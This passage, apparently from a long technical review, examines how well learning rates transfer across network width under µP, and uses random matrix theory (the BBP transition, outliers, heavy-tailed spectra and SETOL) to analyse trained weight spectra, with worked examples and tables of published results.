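On this account, the main effect of µP with independent weight decay is that the wide network's updates start at 1/m of the size they would have without µP and later catch up. Kosson and colleagues tested this by removing µP's scaling and changing the warmup, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises to its peak. The learning rate transferred poorly even with a linear warmup over half of the run. It transferred well when they added a warmup factor that started at 1/m and grew exponentially, though this was less stable at high learning rates and could require tuning.

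These experiments kept standard initialization and attention and applied only µP's learning-rate rule, so they do not test µP as a whole. In residual convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, learning rates again transferred better with independent weight decay than with standard decay, but the best learning rate still shifted with width. The extra warmup was unnecessary for these networks.

### The embedding layer

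µP and standard scaling differ in four places: the learning rates of the embedding and the normalization layers, the initial size of the output weights, and the division in attention. These give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and Kalra and Barkeshli trained all of them. Their models had widths from 128 to 2,048 and trained for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each.

They judged each combination by three measures: how well a smooth formula in width and learning rate fits the final losses, whether a given error in the learning rate raises the loss more or less as the model widens, and the loss that the formula predicts at infinite width. Standard scaling did nearly as well as µP on the last two, but its training was unstable near the best learning rate, and its error on the first measure was about three times that of µP.

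Kalra and Barkeshli removed most of the difference by giving the standard model a constant embedding learning rate, which made it match µP on all three measures. When they made µP's embedding learning rate fall as 1/N, µP became unstable too. The embedding needs a different rule because each token looks up its own vector, so changing an entry by η changes the corresponding feature by η, with no sum over N inputs. With a 1/N learning rate, the embedding takes steps 16 times smaller at width 2,048 than at width 128.

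The early part of training matters most. Slowing the embedding partway through a µP run left a final loss gap of 0.1 to 0.2, and earlier switches left larger gaps. Nobody has explained why a layer that learns too slowly should make training unstable.

The other changes had less consistent effects. The initial size of the output weights made almost no difference, and faster learning in the normalization layers made standard training less stable. Dividing attention scores by d in the standard model, or by √d in µP, made the large model more sensitive to errors in the learning rate. Each configuration was run with one random seed, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

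These results agree with those of Kosson and colleagues more than the papers' titles suggest. Kosson and colleagues held the embedding learning rate fixed at every width, even in their comparison without µP's scaling, and Kalra and Barkeshli found this feature most important. Kalra and Barkeshli, in turn, scaled the hidden learning rate as 1/N and kept ηλ independent of width in all 16 combinations. The two studies disagree about whether weight decay is necessary. Kalra and Barkeshli's most stable combinations transferred reliably without it, and in runs of fixed length, weight decay raised the predicted loss at infinite width. The shorter runs may explain part of this, since 20 billion tokens is about 19,000 steps in the LLaMA experiments.

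### When transfer saves computation

*Tensor Programs V* left open why a small model can be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, as the method requires, while its loss is still far from the large model's. If the losses were close, there would be no reason to train the large model.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, turn this into a condition on rates. Suppose that the best achievable loss at width N lies N^(−α) above its infinite-width value, and that the best learning rate (or its logarithm) lies N^(−β) from its limit. Near a minimum the loss is quadratic, so using the small model's learning rate on a very wide model costs an extra loss of about N^(−2β). Transfer is fast if this cost shrinks faster than the gap N^(−α), which means

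β > α/2

The same condition decides whether transfer saves computation. Suppose one run uses N² units of computation and there is one setting to tune. Searching directly at width N needs a grid with spacing N^(−α/2), and so N^(α/2) runs, because the loss from missing the optimum scales as the square of the spacing. With total computation F, the remaining loss gap falls as F^(−2α/(α+4)), or F^(−0.4) for α = 1. If one instead tunes a small model and uses a fixed share of F for a single wide run, the gap falls as F^(−0.5) for α = β = 1. Ten thousand times as much computation then reduces the gap a hundredfold, compared with about fortyfold for direct search. At β = 1/2 the two methods are equally good.

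µP does not guarantee that the condition holds. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with Adam on a synthetic task under µP. The best learning rate looked stable up to width 8,192 and then jumped, so the value from narrower networks was clearly wrong for wider ones.

To explain why language models behave better, they split the loss reduction from each weight matrix's update into the part from the k directions that lower the loss most and the part from all other directions. In LLaMA-style models under µP, the reduction from the top directions was nearly the same at every width and made up most of the total. The reduction from the other directions improved with width, especially late in training. If the top directions determine the best learning rate, that rate can stop changing with width while the loss is still falling. This is a conjecture, but the data support its main premise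 for Adam and SGD. With Muon, which normalizes each matrix's update as a whole instead of entry by entry, the reduction was spread over many directions.

A mathematical result covers training that lengthens as the network widens. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, study a linear network in which gradient descent trains only one hidden matrix. After T steps, the error along an eigenvector of the data matrix has shrunk by (1 − η × eigenvalue)^T, up to a constant in η. For large T the slowest-shrinking directions dominate, and the best learning rate balances the largest eigenvalue against the smallest positive one. They prove that the cost of transfer, divided by the loss gap between widths, is about

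T / (c√N)

where c is the difference between those two eigenvalues divided by their sum. Transfer is therefore fast if T grows more slowly than √N. For eigenvalues between 0.25 and 2.25, c is 0.8. At N = 10,000 the ratio is then 0.13 after 10 steps and 1.3 after 100, up to constants. The LLaMA runs took about 19,000 steps at a width whose square root is 45, far outside the theorem's range. Fast transfer also fails, even for a fixed number of steps, if all the positive eigenvalues are equal. One learning rate then removes all the learnable error at infinite width, so the whole gap between widths comes from using a slightly wrong value.

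### Longer runs, larger models

The largest direct challenge to µP came in January 2026. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared it with a formula fitted to many small runs with standard scaling. Their models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. With P parameters and D training tokens, the fitted learning rate was proportional to

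P^(−0.22) · D^(−0.35)

so ten times as many parameters lower it by a factor of 1.7, and ten times as much data by 2.2. They trained models of 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the fitted rate gave better results than µP on tests of general knowledge. After a final phase with a falling learning rate, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on the English test, against 42.2% with µP.

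This shows that a well-fitted global rate can beat µP in practice, but it is weak evidence about transfer across width. The µP settings came from a model of 2 billion parameters, so the 4-billion-parameter model was at most twice as wide. The team also borrowed a separate rule to carry the settings over from runs of 200 billion tokens to runs of 500 billion, and an error in that rule would make µP look worse.

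Zhou and colleagues also searched for separate learning rates for the embedding, hidden matrices, output layer and router (the part that assigns tokens to experts), but found no significant gain. This is weak evidence against Kalra and Barkeshli, because the models ranged only from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, with depth growing along with width. If parameters grow as the cube of the width, the width less than doubled, which is too little to reveal a rule that matters over a factor of 16. Their other finding does more to weaken the case for µP's attention rule. Attention scores did not blow up with width under standard scaling, because these models normalize the query and key vectors before comparing them. When the team removed that normalization, the scores blew up again.

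Several studies from 2026 find that µP still transfers learning rates across widths. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports approximate transfer with Muon and with Shampoo, another matrix-level optimizer, and lower loss than standard scaling as models widen. These runs used no weight decay. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), µP transferred the peak learning rate across widths in mixtures of experts, but the best rate was lower for longer runs. The paper corrects for this with a cube-root rule, so a run eight times as long uses half the learning rate. Zhou and colleagues' exponent of 0.35 for the amount of data is almost the same, although they obtained it with standard scaling. µP cannot supply this correction, because its derivation fixes the number of steps.

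Independent weight decay has a related weakness when training runs get longer. With ηλ = 0.0004, old updates fade from the weights over about 2,500 steps, which is 25% of a 10,000-step run but 2.5% of a 100,000-step run. Developers usually train larger models for more steps, and *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that a fixed ηλ conflicts with that practice. When Kalra and Barkeshli trained with 20 tokens per parameter, so that the number of steps grew as N², stronger weight decay made transfer less robust. Making ηλ fall as 1/N² reduced the shift in the best learning rate, but the shape of the loss curve around it still changed with width.

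Holding the weights at a fixed length avoids the balance between weight decay and updates, but does not by itself make the learning rate transfer. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found no transfer in nGPT, a transformer that normalizes its weight vectors, until the model was also reparametrized. Transfer can also fail when depth changes. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) applied the learning rate from a small image model trained on CIFAR to ImageNet models, using µP with independent weight decay. The learning rate transferred to wider models of the same depth, but a much deeper model underfitted.

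## Weight spectra: a random bulk with a few learned outliers

Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that a few directions in each weight matrix determine the best learning rate. If so, those directions should be visible in the matrix's spectrum. At the start of training, the spectrum of a wide weight matrix is a bulk that follows the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Random matrix theory predicts that training leaves this bulk in place but moves a few eigenvalues, called outliers, outside it, and that their eigenvectors encode what the network has learned.

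### The BBP transition

Let W₀ be an N × M matrix of independent random entries with variance 1/N, and let q = M/N be at most 1. Suppose that training adds a signal of rank one:

W = W₀ + θ·uvᵀ

Here u and v are unit vectors, and θ is the strength of the signal. For N = 10,000, M = 2,500 and θ = 1, the signal changes a typical weight by only about 2%. The squared entries of W₀ sum to about 2,500, while those of the signal sum to 1. The signal can still alter the top of the spectrum because its small entries all act in the same direction.

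To find where the outlier sits, suppose that W has a singular value s above the bulk, with singular vectors a and b. Then Wb = s·a and Wᵀa = s·b. Let λ = s² be the corresponding eigenvalue of WᵀW. Eliminating b from the right-hand side and taking the inner product with u gives

u·a = sθ(v·b) × uᵀ(λ − W₀W₀ᵀ)⁻¹u + θ(u·a) × uᵀ(λ − W₀W₀ᵀ)⁻¹W₀v

If u and v are independent of W₀, the last term averages to zero and vanishes as N grows. The factor uᵀ(λ − W₀W₀ᵀ)⁻¹u approaches the average of 1/(λ − λᵢ) over the eigenvalues λᵢ of W₀W₀ᵀ. Call this average m_N, and write m for the same average over the eigenvalues of W₀ᵀW₀. The equation above and its counterpart for b become

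u·a = sθ·m_N·(v·b) and v·b = sθ·m·(u·a)

They have a nonzero solution only if θ²·λ·m·m_N = 1.

W₀W₀ᵀ has the same M nonzero eigenvalues as W₀ᵀW₀ and another N − M that are zero, so λm_N = 1 − q + qλm. The equation that produced the Marchenko–Pastur law in the first section, rewritten in terms of m, is

λ = 1/m + 1/(1 − qm)

Together these give λm_N = 1/(1 − qm). The condition for an outlier is then θ²m = 1 − qm, so m = 1/(q + θ²), and the outlier lies at

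λ = (1 + θ²)(q + θ²)/θ²

Above the bulk, m falls as λ rises. At the bulk's upper edge, (1 + √q)², it equals 1/(q + √q). The solution therefore lies outside the bulk only if

θ² > √q

This threshold is the BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who published a version of it in 2005. The same calculation gives the squared overlap between v and the outlier's eigenvector as (θ⁴ − q)/(θ²(θ² + q)). For q = 1/4, the bulk ends at 2.25 and the threshold is θ = 0.71.

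| Signal strength θ | Largest eigenvalue | Squared overlap of its eigenvector with v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 (edge of the bulk) | 0 |
| 0.71 | 2.25 (edge of the bulk) | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 1.41 | 3.375 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 5.31 | 0.93 |

Without noise, a signal with θ = 1 would have an eigenvalue of 1, in the middle of the bulk, but the noise raises it to 2.5. A signal below the threshold does not change the top of the spectrum, and the top eigenvector contains no information about v.

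At every training step, each example adds a multiple of gφᵀ/N to a hidden matrix, where φ holds the activations below the matrix and g the backward signals above it. Both vectors have N entries of order one, so each has a length of about √N, and the signal strength θ is of the same order as γ₀, which sets how far the features move. In the lazy regime γ₀ is about 1/√N, so at N = 10,000 the signal strength is about 0.01, well below the threshold of 1 for an outlier to appear in a square matrix. Outliers in hidden matrices are therefore a sign of feature learning.

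### What keeps the bulk in place

By a standard inequality, when an update is added to a matrix, the squared changes in the singular values add up to at most the sum of the update's squared entries. If that sum is 4 for the total update from training, at most 16 singular values can move by more than 0.5, however large the matrix is. This holds even if the update depends on the initial weights W₀. Training can therefore move the bulk only if the sum of the total update's squared entries grows in proportion to the number of singular values.

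Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, proved that the update is small enough to leave the bulk in place for two-layer networks with the lazy 1/√N output scale. In their setting, width, input dimension and number of examples grow in proportion, and full-batch gradient descent trains only the first layer. The tangent kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero, so the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. The total length of the steps is therefore bounded, and too short to move the bulk of the weight matrix's spectrum or of either kernel's.

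The proof requires a smooth activation, a network wide enough relative to the input dimension, and a learning rate below a constant times the number of examples. It does not rule out outliers. For a learning rate of order one and a fixed number of steps, Wang and colleagues proved the stronger result that the change in the weights vanishes as the network grows, so no eigenvalue moves in the limit.

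They also trained a network of 1,500 tanh neurons on 2,000 noisy examples in 1,000 dimensions. The target depended mainly on one direction of the input. All four runs started from the same weights.

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Test error | Spectrum after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 | 0.364 | initial bulk |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.369 | initial bulk |
| SGD | 22 | 0.238 | bulk and one outlier |
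| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | heavy tail |

The linearized network had a test error of 0.319. The two runs that kept the initial spectrum did worse, and the other two did better. In the run with an outlier, the outlier's eigenvector aligned with the target direction. A large enough learning rate can thus produce feature learning at finite width, even under the lazy output scale.

### Learned directions that depend on the initial weights

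The derivation of the outlier formula dropped the term uᵀ(λ − W₀W₀ᵀ)⁻¹W₀v because it assumed that u and v are independent of W₀. Bordelon points out that this assumption fails in trained networks. As the section on deep networks showed, the activations φ already contain a multiple of W₀ᵀg after one update, so the signal that training adds to W₀ depends partly on W₀.

A small example shows how much this matters. Take a square matrix, so q = 1 and the bulk ends at 4. Let u be a random direction and v = W₀ᵀu, which has a length of about one. Then

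W = W₀ + θ·uuᵀW₀ = (1 + θuuᵀ)W₀

The signal stretches W₀ by a factor of 1 + θ along u. An outlier appears once θ exceeds 0.41, whereas the classical formula puts the threshold at 1. At θ = 1 the classical formula predicts no outlier, but the matrix has one at 5.33. If the signal has the opposite sign, v = −W₀ᵀu, it first cancels part of W₀, and an outlier appears only when θ exceeds 2.41. Whether an outlier appears therefore depends on more than the signal's strength.

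*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) corrects the formula with a two-level dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT). The first level is the theory of training described earlier, which gives the correlation and response functions of φ and g.

The second level finds the eigenvalues of the trained matrix W. A probe vector ψ evolves in a fictitious time τ according to

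dψ/dτ = WᵀWψ

The part of ψ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ grows as exp(λτ), so the growth rates give the spectrum. The probe doesn't affect training, but the same W₀ appears in the equations for both. The calculation averages over W₀ in both at once, which preserves the dependence that the classical derivation ignores.

The probe's average response gives the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. To find the outliers, the theory follows four numbers for each learned pair (g, φ). Two are the probe's overlaps with φ and with g. The other two measure how strongly the probe responds to small changes in the random fields W₀ᵀg and W₀φ. With S learned pairs, these numbers obey 4S linear equations. Their coefficients form a matrix A(λ) that contains the correlation and response functions from the first level, and the outliers are the values of λ outside the bulk at which

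det A(λ) = 0

The case of a square matrix with a single learned pair, in which g does not depend on W₀, is simple enough to write out. The determinant condition becomes

(1 − m)/m = C_φC_g + 2RC_g

where C_φ and C_g are the mean squared entries of φ and g, and R is the average response of φ to W₀ᵀg. The product C_φC_g equals θ². If R = 0, this is the classical condition for q = 1. In the example above, RC_g = θ, so the right-hand side is θ² + 2θ and 1/m = (1 + θ)². At θ = 1, m is 1/4, and λ = 1/m + 1/(1 − m) = 5.33, the correct position.

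Bordelon's tutorial shows what happens if one skips this step in a symmetric model whose learned directions come from the random matrix's own dynamics. The naive calculation uses an independent copy of the random matrix for the probe, which leads to a condition on an S × S matrix with no response functions. Using the same random matrix for the probe and the dynamics gives a 2S × 2S condition that includes them. Lauditi and colleagues simulated a similar symmetric model for 200 small time steps, and the eigenvalues that had left the bulk lay where the corrected condition predicted.

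They then tested the theory on tanh networks with three hidden layers, trained to learn a quadratic function of one projection of a 10-dimensional input. The theory predicted the feature kernels and the largest eigenvalue of the hidden weight matrices throughout training. It also reproduced the irregular path of the largest eigenvalue in a network with two hidden layers trained by minibatch SGD.

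In the infinite-width theory, networks of very different widths train identically, so the theory cannot explain how outliers depend on width. Lauditi and colleagues therefore studied deep linear networks in a limit where the width, input dimension and number of examples grow in proportion. The bulk stayed in place, and one outlier emerged for each network output. Under µP, the outliers left the bulk at nearly the same time and followed nearly the same path at different widths, whereas under the 1/√N scaling their paths depended strongly on width. The outliers in these networks also determine the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, which limits the learning rate, so the networks provide a solvable example of Ghosh and colleagues' conjecture about learning rates.

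The theory requires a lot of computation for real training runs because the computing time grows as S³, where S is the number of steps times the batch size. For 1,000 steps with 128 images each, A(λ) would have 512,000 rows.

### Spectra of image and language models

Lauditi and colleagues therefore tested the general picture on larger networks, all trained under µP, without computing the exact positions of the outliers.

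The CIFAR-10 experiments used residual convolutional networks with five blocks, trained for 1,000 SGD steps on batches of 128 images. Each convolutional layer was turned into a matrix by grouping one spatial index of the filters with the output channels and the other with the input channels. At every width, the bulk stayed in place and a few outliers separated from it. These outliers evolved in nearly the same way at width 256 as at width 2,048. Each run made 128,000 rank-one updates, yet only a few eigenvalues left the bulk, so most of the updates must have pointed in a few shared directions. The infinite-width theory assumes a fixed number of updates, but its description of a bulk with a few outliers evidently holds outside that assumption too.

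On larger tasks, the bulk itself changed. An 18-layer residual network (ResNet18) of width 256 learned ImageNet in one pass through the data, and its test loss began to fall after about 100,000 images. Over the same run, the bulk of a hidden layer's spectrum shifted left and a tail grew beyond its right edge. The spectra changed even more in six-layer language models trained on 4 billion tokens of web text, and a fixed bulk with a few outliers does not fit them at any of the widths.

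| Task | Width | Number of outputs | Outputs divided by width | Spectrum after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 to 2,048 | 10 | 0.04 to 0.005 | same bulk, a few outliers |
| ImageNet | 256 | 1,000 | 4 | shifted bulk, right tail |
| Web text | 192 to 1,536 | about 50,000 | 260 to 33 | bulk reshaped |

Lauditi and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of outputs. A classifier needs one output per class, and a language model needs one per token in its vocabulary. The comparison is suggestive, but the networks differed in more than their number of outputs. The CIFAR-10 networks used SGD, and the other two kinds used Adam. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, switching to Adam was enough to give a network with a single output a heavy-tailed spectrum.

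The language models also used a weight decay of 0.1. At the learning rate from the LLaMA example in the previous section, that would shrink the initial random part of the weights to 37% of its size within 2,500 steps, and its eigenvalues to 14%, so the bulk would move even if the model learned nothing. Training one architecture with 10 and with 1,000 outputs, using the same optimizer and no weight decay, would distinguish these explanations.

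### When the network has as many outputs as neurons

Each output has its own backward signal, so one step of training on C outputs can change a hidden matrix in as many as C independent directions. If C stays fixed as the width grows, these directions' share of the spectrum shrinks to zero. If C grows in proportion to the width, the squared size of the update can grow along with the number of eigenvalues, and the inequality no longer guarantees that the bulk is preserved.

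Lauditi and colleagues solved a model of this case, a linear network with D inputs, N hidden neurons and C outputs. The targets are a random linear function of the input, and the data are unlimited. After one gradient step from random weights,

W = W₀ + (γ₀/√C)·AB

where the entries of all the matrices now have variance one, A holds the N × C initial output weights, B is the C × D matrix of the target function, and the learning rate is one. The spectrum in question is that of WᵀW/N.

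It is easiest to compute when N is much larger than D and C. Then W₀ᵀW₀/N and AᵀA/N both approach the identity, the cross terms vanish, and

WᵀW/N → 1 + γ₀²·BᵀB/C

BᵀB/C is also a random matrix with a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, with the ratio D/C in place of q. With D = 1,000 inputs and γ₀ = 1, all 1,000 eigenvalues equal 1 before the step. After the step, they depend on the number of outputs, C.

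| Outputs C | Eigenvalues after one step |
|---|---|
| 10 | 990 still at 1, and 10 between 82 and 122 |
| 1,000 | all between 1 and 5 |
| 4,000 | all between 1.25 and 3.25 |

The average eigenvalue rises from 1 to 2 in each case. With 10 outputs, ten eigenvalues account for the whole increase and become outliers. With 4,000 outputs, every eigenvalue moves and nothing remains of the original spectrum.

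The upper edge still converges as the network widens. At C = 4D and γ₀ = 1, the largest eigenvalue exceeds its infinite-width value by a fraction of about 3.3D/N, or 33% at N = 10D and 3.3% at N = 100D. Networks of different widths can therefore behave similarly even with a reshaped bulk, if they are wide enough.

The one-step spectra resemble those of trained language models only qualitatively. The calculation works because W₀, A and B are independent before the first step. After that step the layers become correlated, and it is still an open problem how to track those correlations for a number of directions proportional to the width. The model also gives every output an equally strong random target, whereas in real text some words are far more common than others.

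The BBP description can still hold when the number of outliers grows with the size of the matrix. Afanasiev, Berlyand and Kiyashko (2026), in *Asymptotic behavior of eigenvalues of large rank perturbations of large random matrices*, studied a symmetric N × N random matrix plus a fixed signal matrix, letting the number of the signal's outliers grow without limit but more slowly than N. Each outlier then moves as if it were the only one. When the rest of the signal is zero and the noise has variance σ²/N, an outlier of size θ > σ moves to θ + σ²/θ. In their simulation of a three-layer network, the number of outliers in the learned part rose with the size of the matrix, which suggests that such cases occur. The theorem assumes that the signal is independent of the noise, so it does not cover the dependence that the two-level theory handles.

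One model with many outputs is simple enough to follow through the whole of training. Let a single N × M matrix W learn to copy a teacher matrix θ*·uvᵀ on random inputs with independent entries of variance one. Each of the N outputs has its own target, so every entry of W receives a correction. With unlimited data, each step of gradient descent multiplies the difference between W and the teacher by 1 − η. After t steps

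W = aW₀ + (1 − a)θ*·uvᵀ, where a = (1 − η)ᵗ

The bulk shrinks towards zero while the signal grows. The teacher does not depend on W₀, so the classical formula applies at every step. If the initial entries have variance σ²/N, an outlier appears once

(1 − a)θ*/(aσ) > q^(1/4)

Larger initial weights delay this transition but cannot prevent it. For q = 1/4, θ* = 1 and η = 0.1, it happens at step 6 if σ = 1, step 9 if σ = 2 and step 20 if σ = 10.

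SGD changes both parts of this picture. With batches of B Gaussian inputs, the mean squared difference from the teacher is multiplied at each step by

1 − 2η + η²(1 + (M + 1)/B)

For M = 2,500 and B = 250, training converges only if η is below 0.18, compared with 2 for gradient descent on unlimited data. At η = 0.1, the mean squared size of the random part is still 57% of its initial value after six steps, compared with 28% without batch noise. The noise also shrinks some directions more than others, so the bulk no longer has the Marchenko–Pastur shape. SGD noise also pushes neighbouring eigenvalues apart, which a later section covers.

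After six steps the signal still has rank one, but only 43% of its squared length lies along the teacher's uvᵀ. The rest comes from the random choice of batches. An outlier in a matrix trained with small batches can therefore contain substantial sampling noise as well as what the network has learned.

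## Heavy-tailed weight spectra and what they are said to predict

The spectra of the language models that Lauditi and colleagues trained do not fit a fixed bulk with a few outliers. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, had already reported such spectra in nearly all the large networks they examined, including the image classifiers AlexNet and Inception. They described the large eigenvalues with a power law and called the effect heavy-tailed self-regularization, because training seemed to restrain the weights without an explicit penalty. Later papers claim that the exponent of the power law predicts a network's test accuracy without test data.

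### Fitting the exponent

A spectrum has a power-law tail if its density falls as

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

between a starting point λ_min and the largest eigenvalue λ_max. In this section α always means this tail exponent. The share of the tail that lies beyond 10λ_min is 10^(−(α−1)), or 10% for α = 2 and 1% for α = 3, so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

For a given λ_min with n eigenvalues above it, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

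α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

Researchers usually try many values of λ_min and keep the one that gives the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the fitted law and the data.

The formula returns an exponent for any spectrum, even one without a power law. For a square random matrix, whose Marchenko–Pastur bulk runs from 0 to 4, it gives α = 2.5 with λ_min = 1. The fitted law puts 12% of the tail beyond 4, where the matrix has no eigenvalues. An exponent therefore means little unless the fit is also tested.

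Tests for a power-law tail have little range to work with, because the largest of n tail eigenvalues lies near λ_min·n^(1/(α−1)), where λ_min is the start of the tail and α is the exponent of the density. With 100 eigenvalues in the tail and α = 3, the power law covers about a factor of 10.

| α | λ_max divided by λ_min |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 2.5 |

Many smooth curves look like a power law over a factor of five.

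### From random to heavy-tailed

Martin and Mahoney sorted spectra into five phases of increasing self-regularization and a sixth, pathological one.

| Phase | Spectrum |
|---|---|
| Random-like | Marchenko–Pastur bulk |
| Bleeding-out | eigenvalues gather just beyond the bulk's upper edge |
| Bulk plus spikes | bulk and a few clear outliers |
| Bulk-decay | the upper edge dissolves into a tail |
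| Heavy-tailed | power-law tail, with no scale that separates signal from noise |
| Rank-collapse | a few huge eigenvalues, the rest near zero |

The weight spectra of small, older networks such as LeNet5 did not develop past bulk plus spikes. The spectra of a small version of AlexNet changed from random-like to heavy-tailed, and its test accuracy rose, as the batch size fell from 500 to 2. Extreme weight decay caused rank-collapse in this network.

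The model for the heavy-tailed phase is a matrix of independent entries that themselves follow a power law. If an entry exceeds x with probability proportional to x^(−μ), the largest eigenvalues of WᵀW are close to the squares of the largest entries. An eigenvalue then exceeds λ with probability proportional to λ^(−μ/2), so

α = 1 + μ/2

Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, call a spectrum weakly heavy-tailed if α is above 6, heavy-tailed between 2 and 6, and very heavy-tailed below 2. Random matrices with heavy-tailed entries are only an analogy for trained weight matrices. Martin and Hinrichs report that the entries of trained matrices almost always fit a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential, so the spectrum's heavy tail must come from correlations between entries.

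### Whether the tails are power laws

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, tested whether the tails follow a power law. A power law has a constant slope on a log-log plot of the cumulative distribution against λ. In most of their networks the slope kept changing. In one layer of the image network VGG19, the slope was about one for intermediate eigenvalues and about two for the largest. They also compared each fit with 2,500 synthetic samples drawn from the fitted law, and rejected the power law in six of eight cases. In the VGG19 layer the test narrowly failed to reject it (p = 0.059), but a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted better.

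Thamm and colleagues computed their p-values with the same published method that Martin and Hinrichs use, which estimates α and λ_min together. Their result therefore isn't open to the objection Martin and Hinrichs made to another group that found no power laws, which was that this is likely to happen when the two are not estimated together. A better reply is that the exact form of the spectrum matters little. Martin and Hinrichs accept that a cutoff often improves the fit, and attribute the cutoff to the finite size of the matrices. On that view α summarizes how slowly the spectrum decays, which is also how Thamm and colleagues think it should be treated. But if α is only a summary, the theory of power-law matrices gives no reason to expect it to predict accuracy, and the claim that it does depends on the correlations.

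### Correlations with accuracy

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) examined hundreds of published networks in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*. Their main measure is the weighted exponent, the average over layers of α·log λ_max, which should be smaller for better networks. They compared it with the average of log λ_max alone. The comparison below shows the share of the variation in test error that each measure explains within four series of image networks.

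| Series | Number of networks | Weighted exponent | log λ_max alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These correlations are high, but the networks in a series differ mainly in depth. Deeper ones are usually more accurate, so any quantity that changes steadily with depth will correlate with accuracy. In two of the four series, log λ_max correlated more strongly with accuracy without the exponent.

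The results for language models were mixed. The weighted exponent fell from 9.7 for the medium version of GPT-2 to 7.2 for the largest, as expected. But the original GPT scored 7.0, while the small GPT-2, which has the same architecture and was trained on better data, scored 9.6. Martin and colleagues attribute this to unusually small values of λ_max in the original GPT, and note that many of its layers had very large exponents. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the failure. They also urge caution when comparing very different architectures.

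A contest on predicting generalization allowed a better test, because its organizers had varied batch size, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and weight decay at fixed depth. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, analysed about 150 of its networks. Within each group of equal depth, the average exponent was lower for the more accurate networks, as their theory predicts. On one of the two tasks, the trend reversed when they pooled the groups, an example of Simpson's paradox. The average of log λ_max fell with accuracy in the pooled data but rose with it within groups, although standard bounds associate small norms with good generalization.

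Multiplying the two measures removed the paradox, which explains why the weighted exponent does well when both depth and training settings vary. The results at fixed depth are the best evidence for the exponent, since differences in depth can't produce them. They still don't show that heavy tails improve accuracy, because reducing the batch size changed both the tails and the accuracy in the 2018 experiments.

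### What SETOL adds

*SETOL*, the semi-empirical theory of learning that Martin and Hinrichs published in July 2025, tries to derive the exponent's usefulness instead of assuming it. It treats a trained layer as a teacher and averages over random student matrices with a spectrum of the same form. The squared overlap between student and teacher measures the layer's contribution to accuracy. For wide layers, the average reduces to a sum over the tail eigenvalues,

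quality² = Σ G(λᵢ)

where G is an integral of the R-transform, a function that encodes the spectrum in much the same way as the logarithm of a characteristic function encodes a probability distribution. Inserting a suitable model of the spectrum then gives the exponent-based measures.

The derivation requires that the part of the layer that generalizes lie in the eigenvectors of the tail. It also requires a new condition on the tail eigenvalues:

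Σ ln λᵢ = 0, so their product is 1

For an exact power law, the average of ln λ over the tail is ln λ_min + 1/(α − 1), so the condition holds if λ_min = exp(−1/(α − 1)), which is 0.37 for α = 2 and 0.61 for α = 3. Martin and Hinrichs compared this starting point with the one from the power-law fit and found that the two agree best when α is near 2, in a three-layer network they trained themselves and in published networks. They propose α = 2 as the sign of an ideally trained layer. When they overloaded a single layer, α fell below 2 and the network overfitted.

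This gives the theory a prediction that could have failed, but doubling every weight multiplies each λ by 4 and breaks the condition, so the test depends on how one normalizes the matrix. The argument for α = 2 as a critical value is also imprecise. Martin and Hinrichs point out that the variance of a power law is infinite below 2, but it is already infinite below 3, and it is the mean that first becomes infinite at 2. Finally, the theory takes the trained spectrum as its input, so it cannot explain why training produces a heavy tail.

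*SETOL* also proposed a sign of overfitting that doesn't require an exponent. Shuffling the entries of a weight matrix destroys their arrangement but keeps their values, so the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix should follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. An outlier that remains after shuffling, which the paper calls a correlation trap, must come from the values themselves. By the BBP threshold, a single weight in a 200 × 200 layer produces such an outlier if it is more than about 14 times the typical size.

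Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, tested this on networks that show grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data. They kept training, for up to ten million steps, until test accuracy fell. In the first layer of a network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, they found no traps before the jump or at peak accuracy, and nine after the collapse. Traps also appeared during the decline in a small transformer that learned modular addition and in a GPT-2-style model. Removing the traps improved accuracy on new data more than an equally large edit to the largest weights.

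Low test accuracy alone could not distinguish the periods before and after generalization, so the test adds information to the usual accuracy curves. Traps are not always harmful. Prakash and Martin rank them by how much removing each one changes the outputs on random inputs, but need labelled data to tell whether the change helps. They found many traps in OpenAI's open-weight models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, but did not test whether these traps hurt the models.

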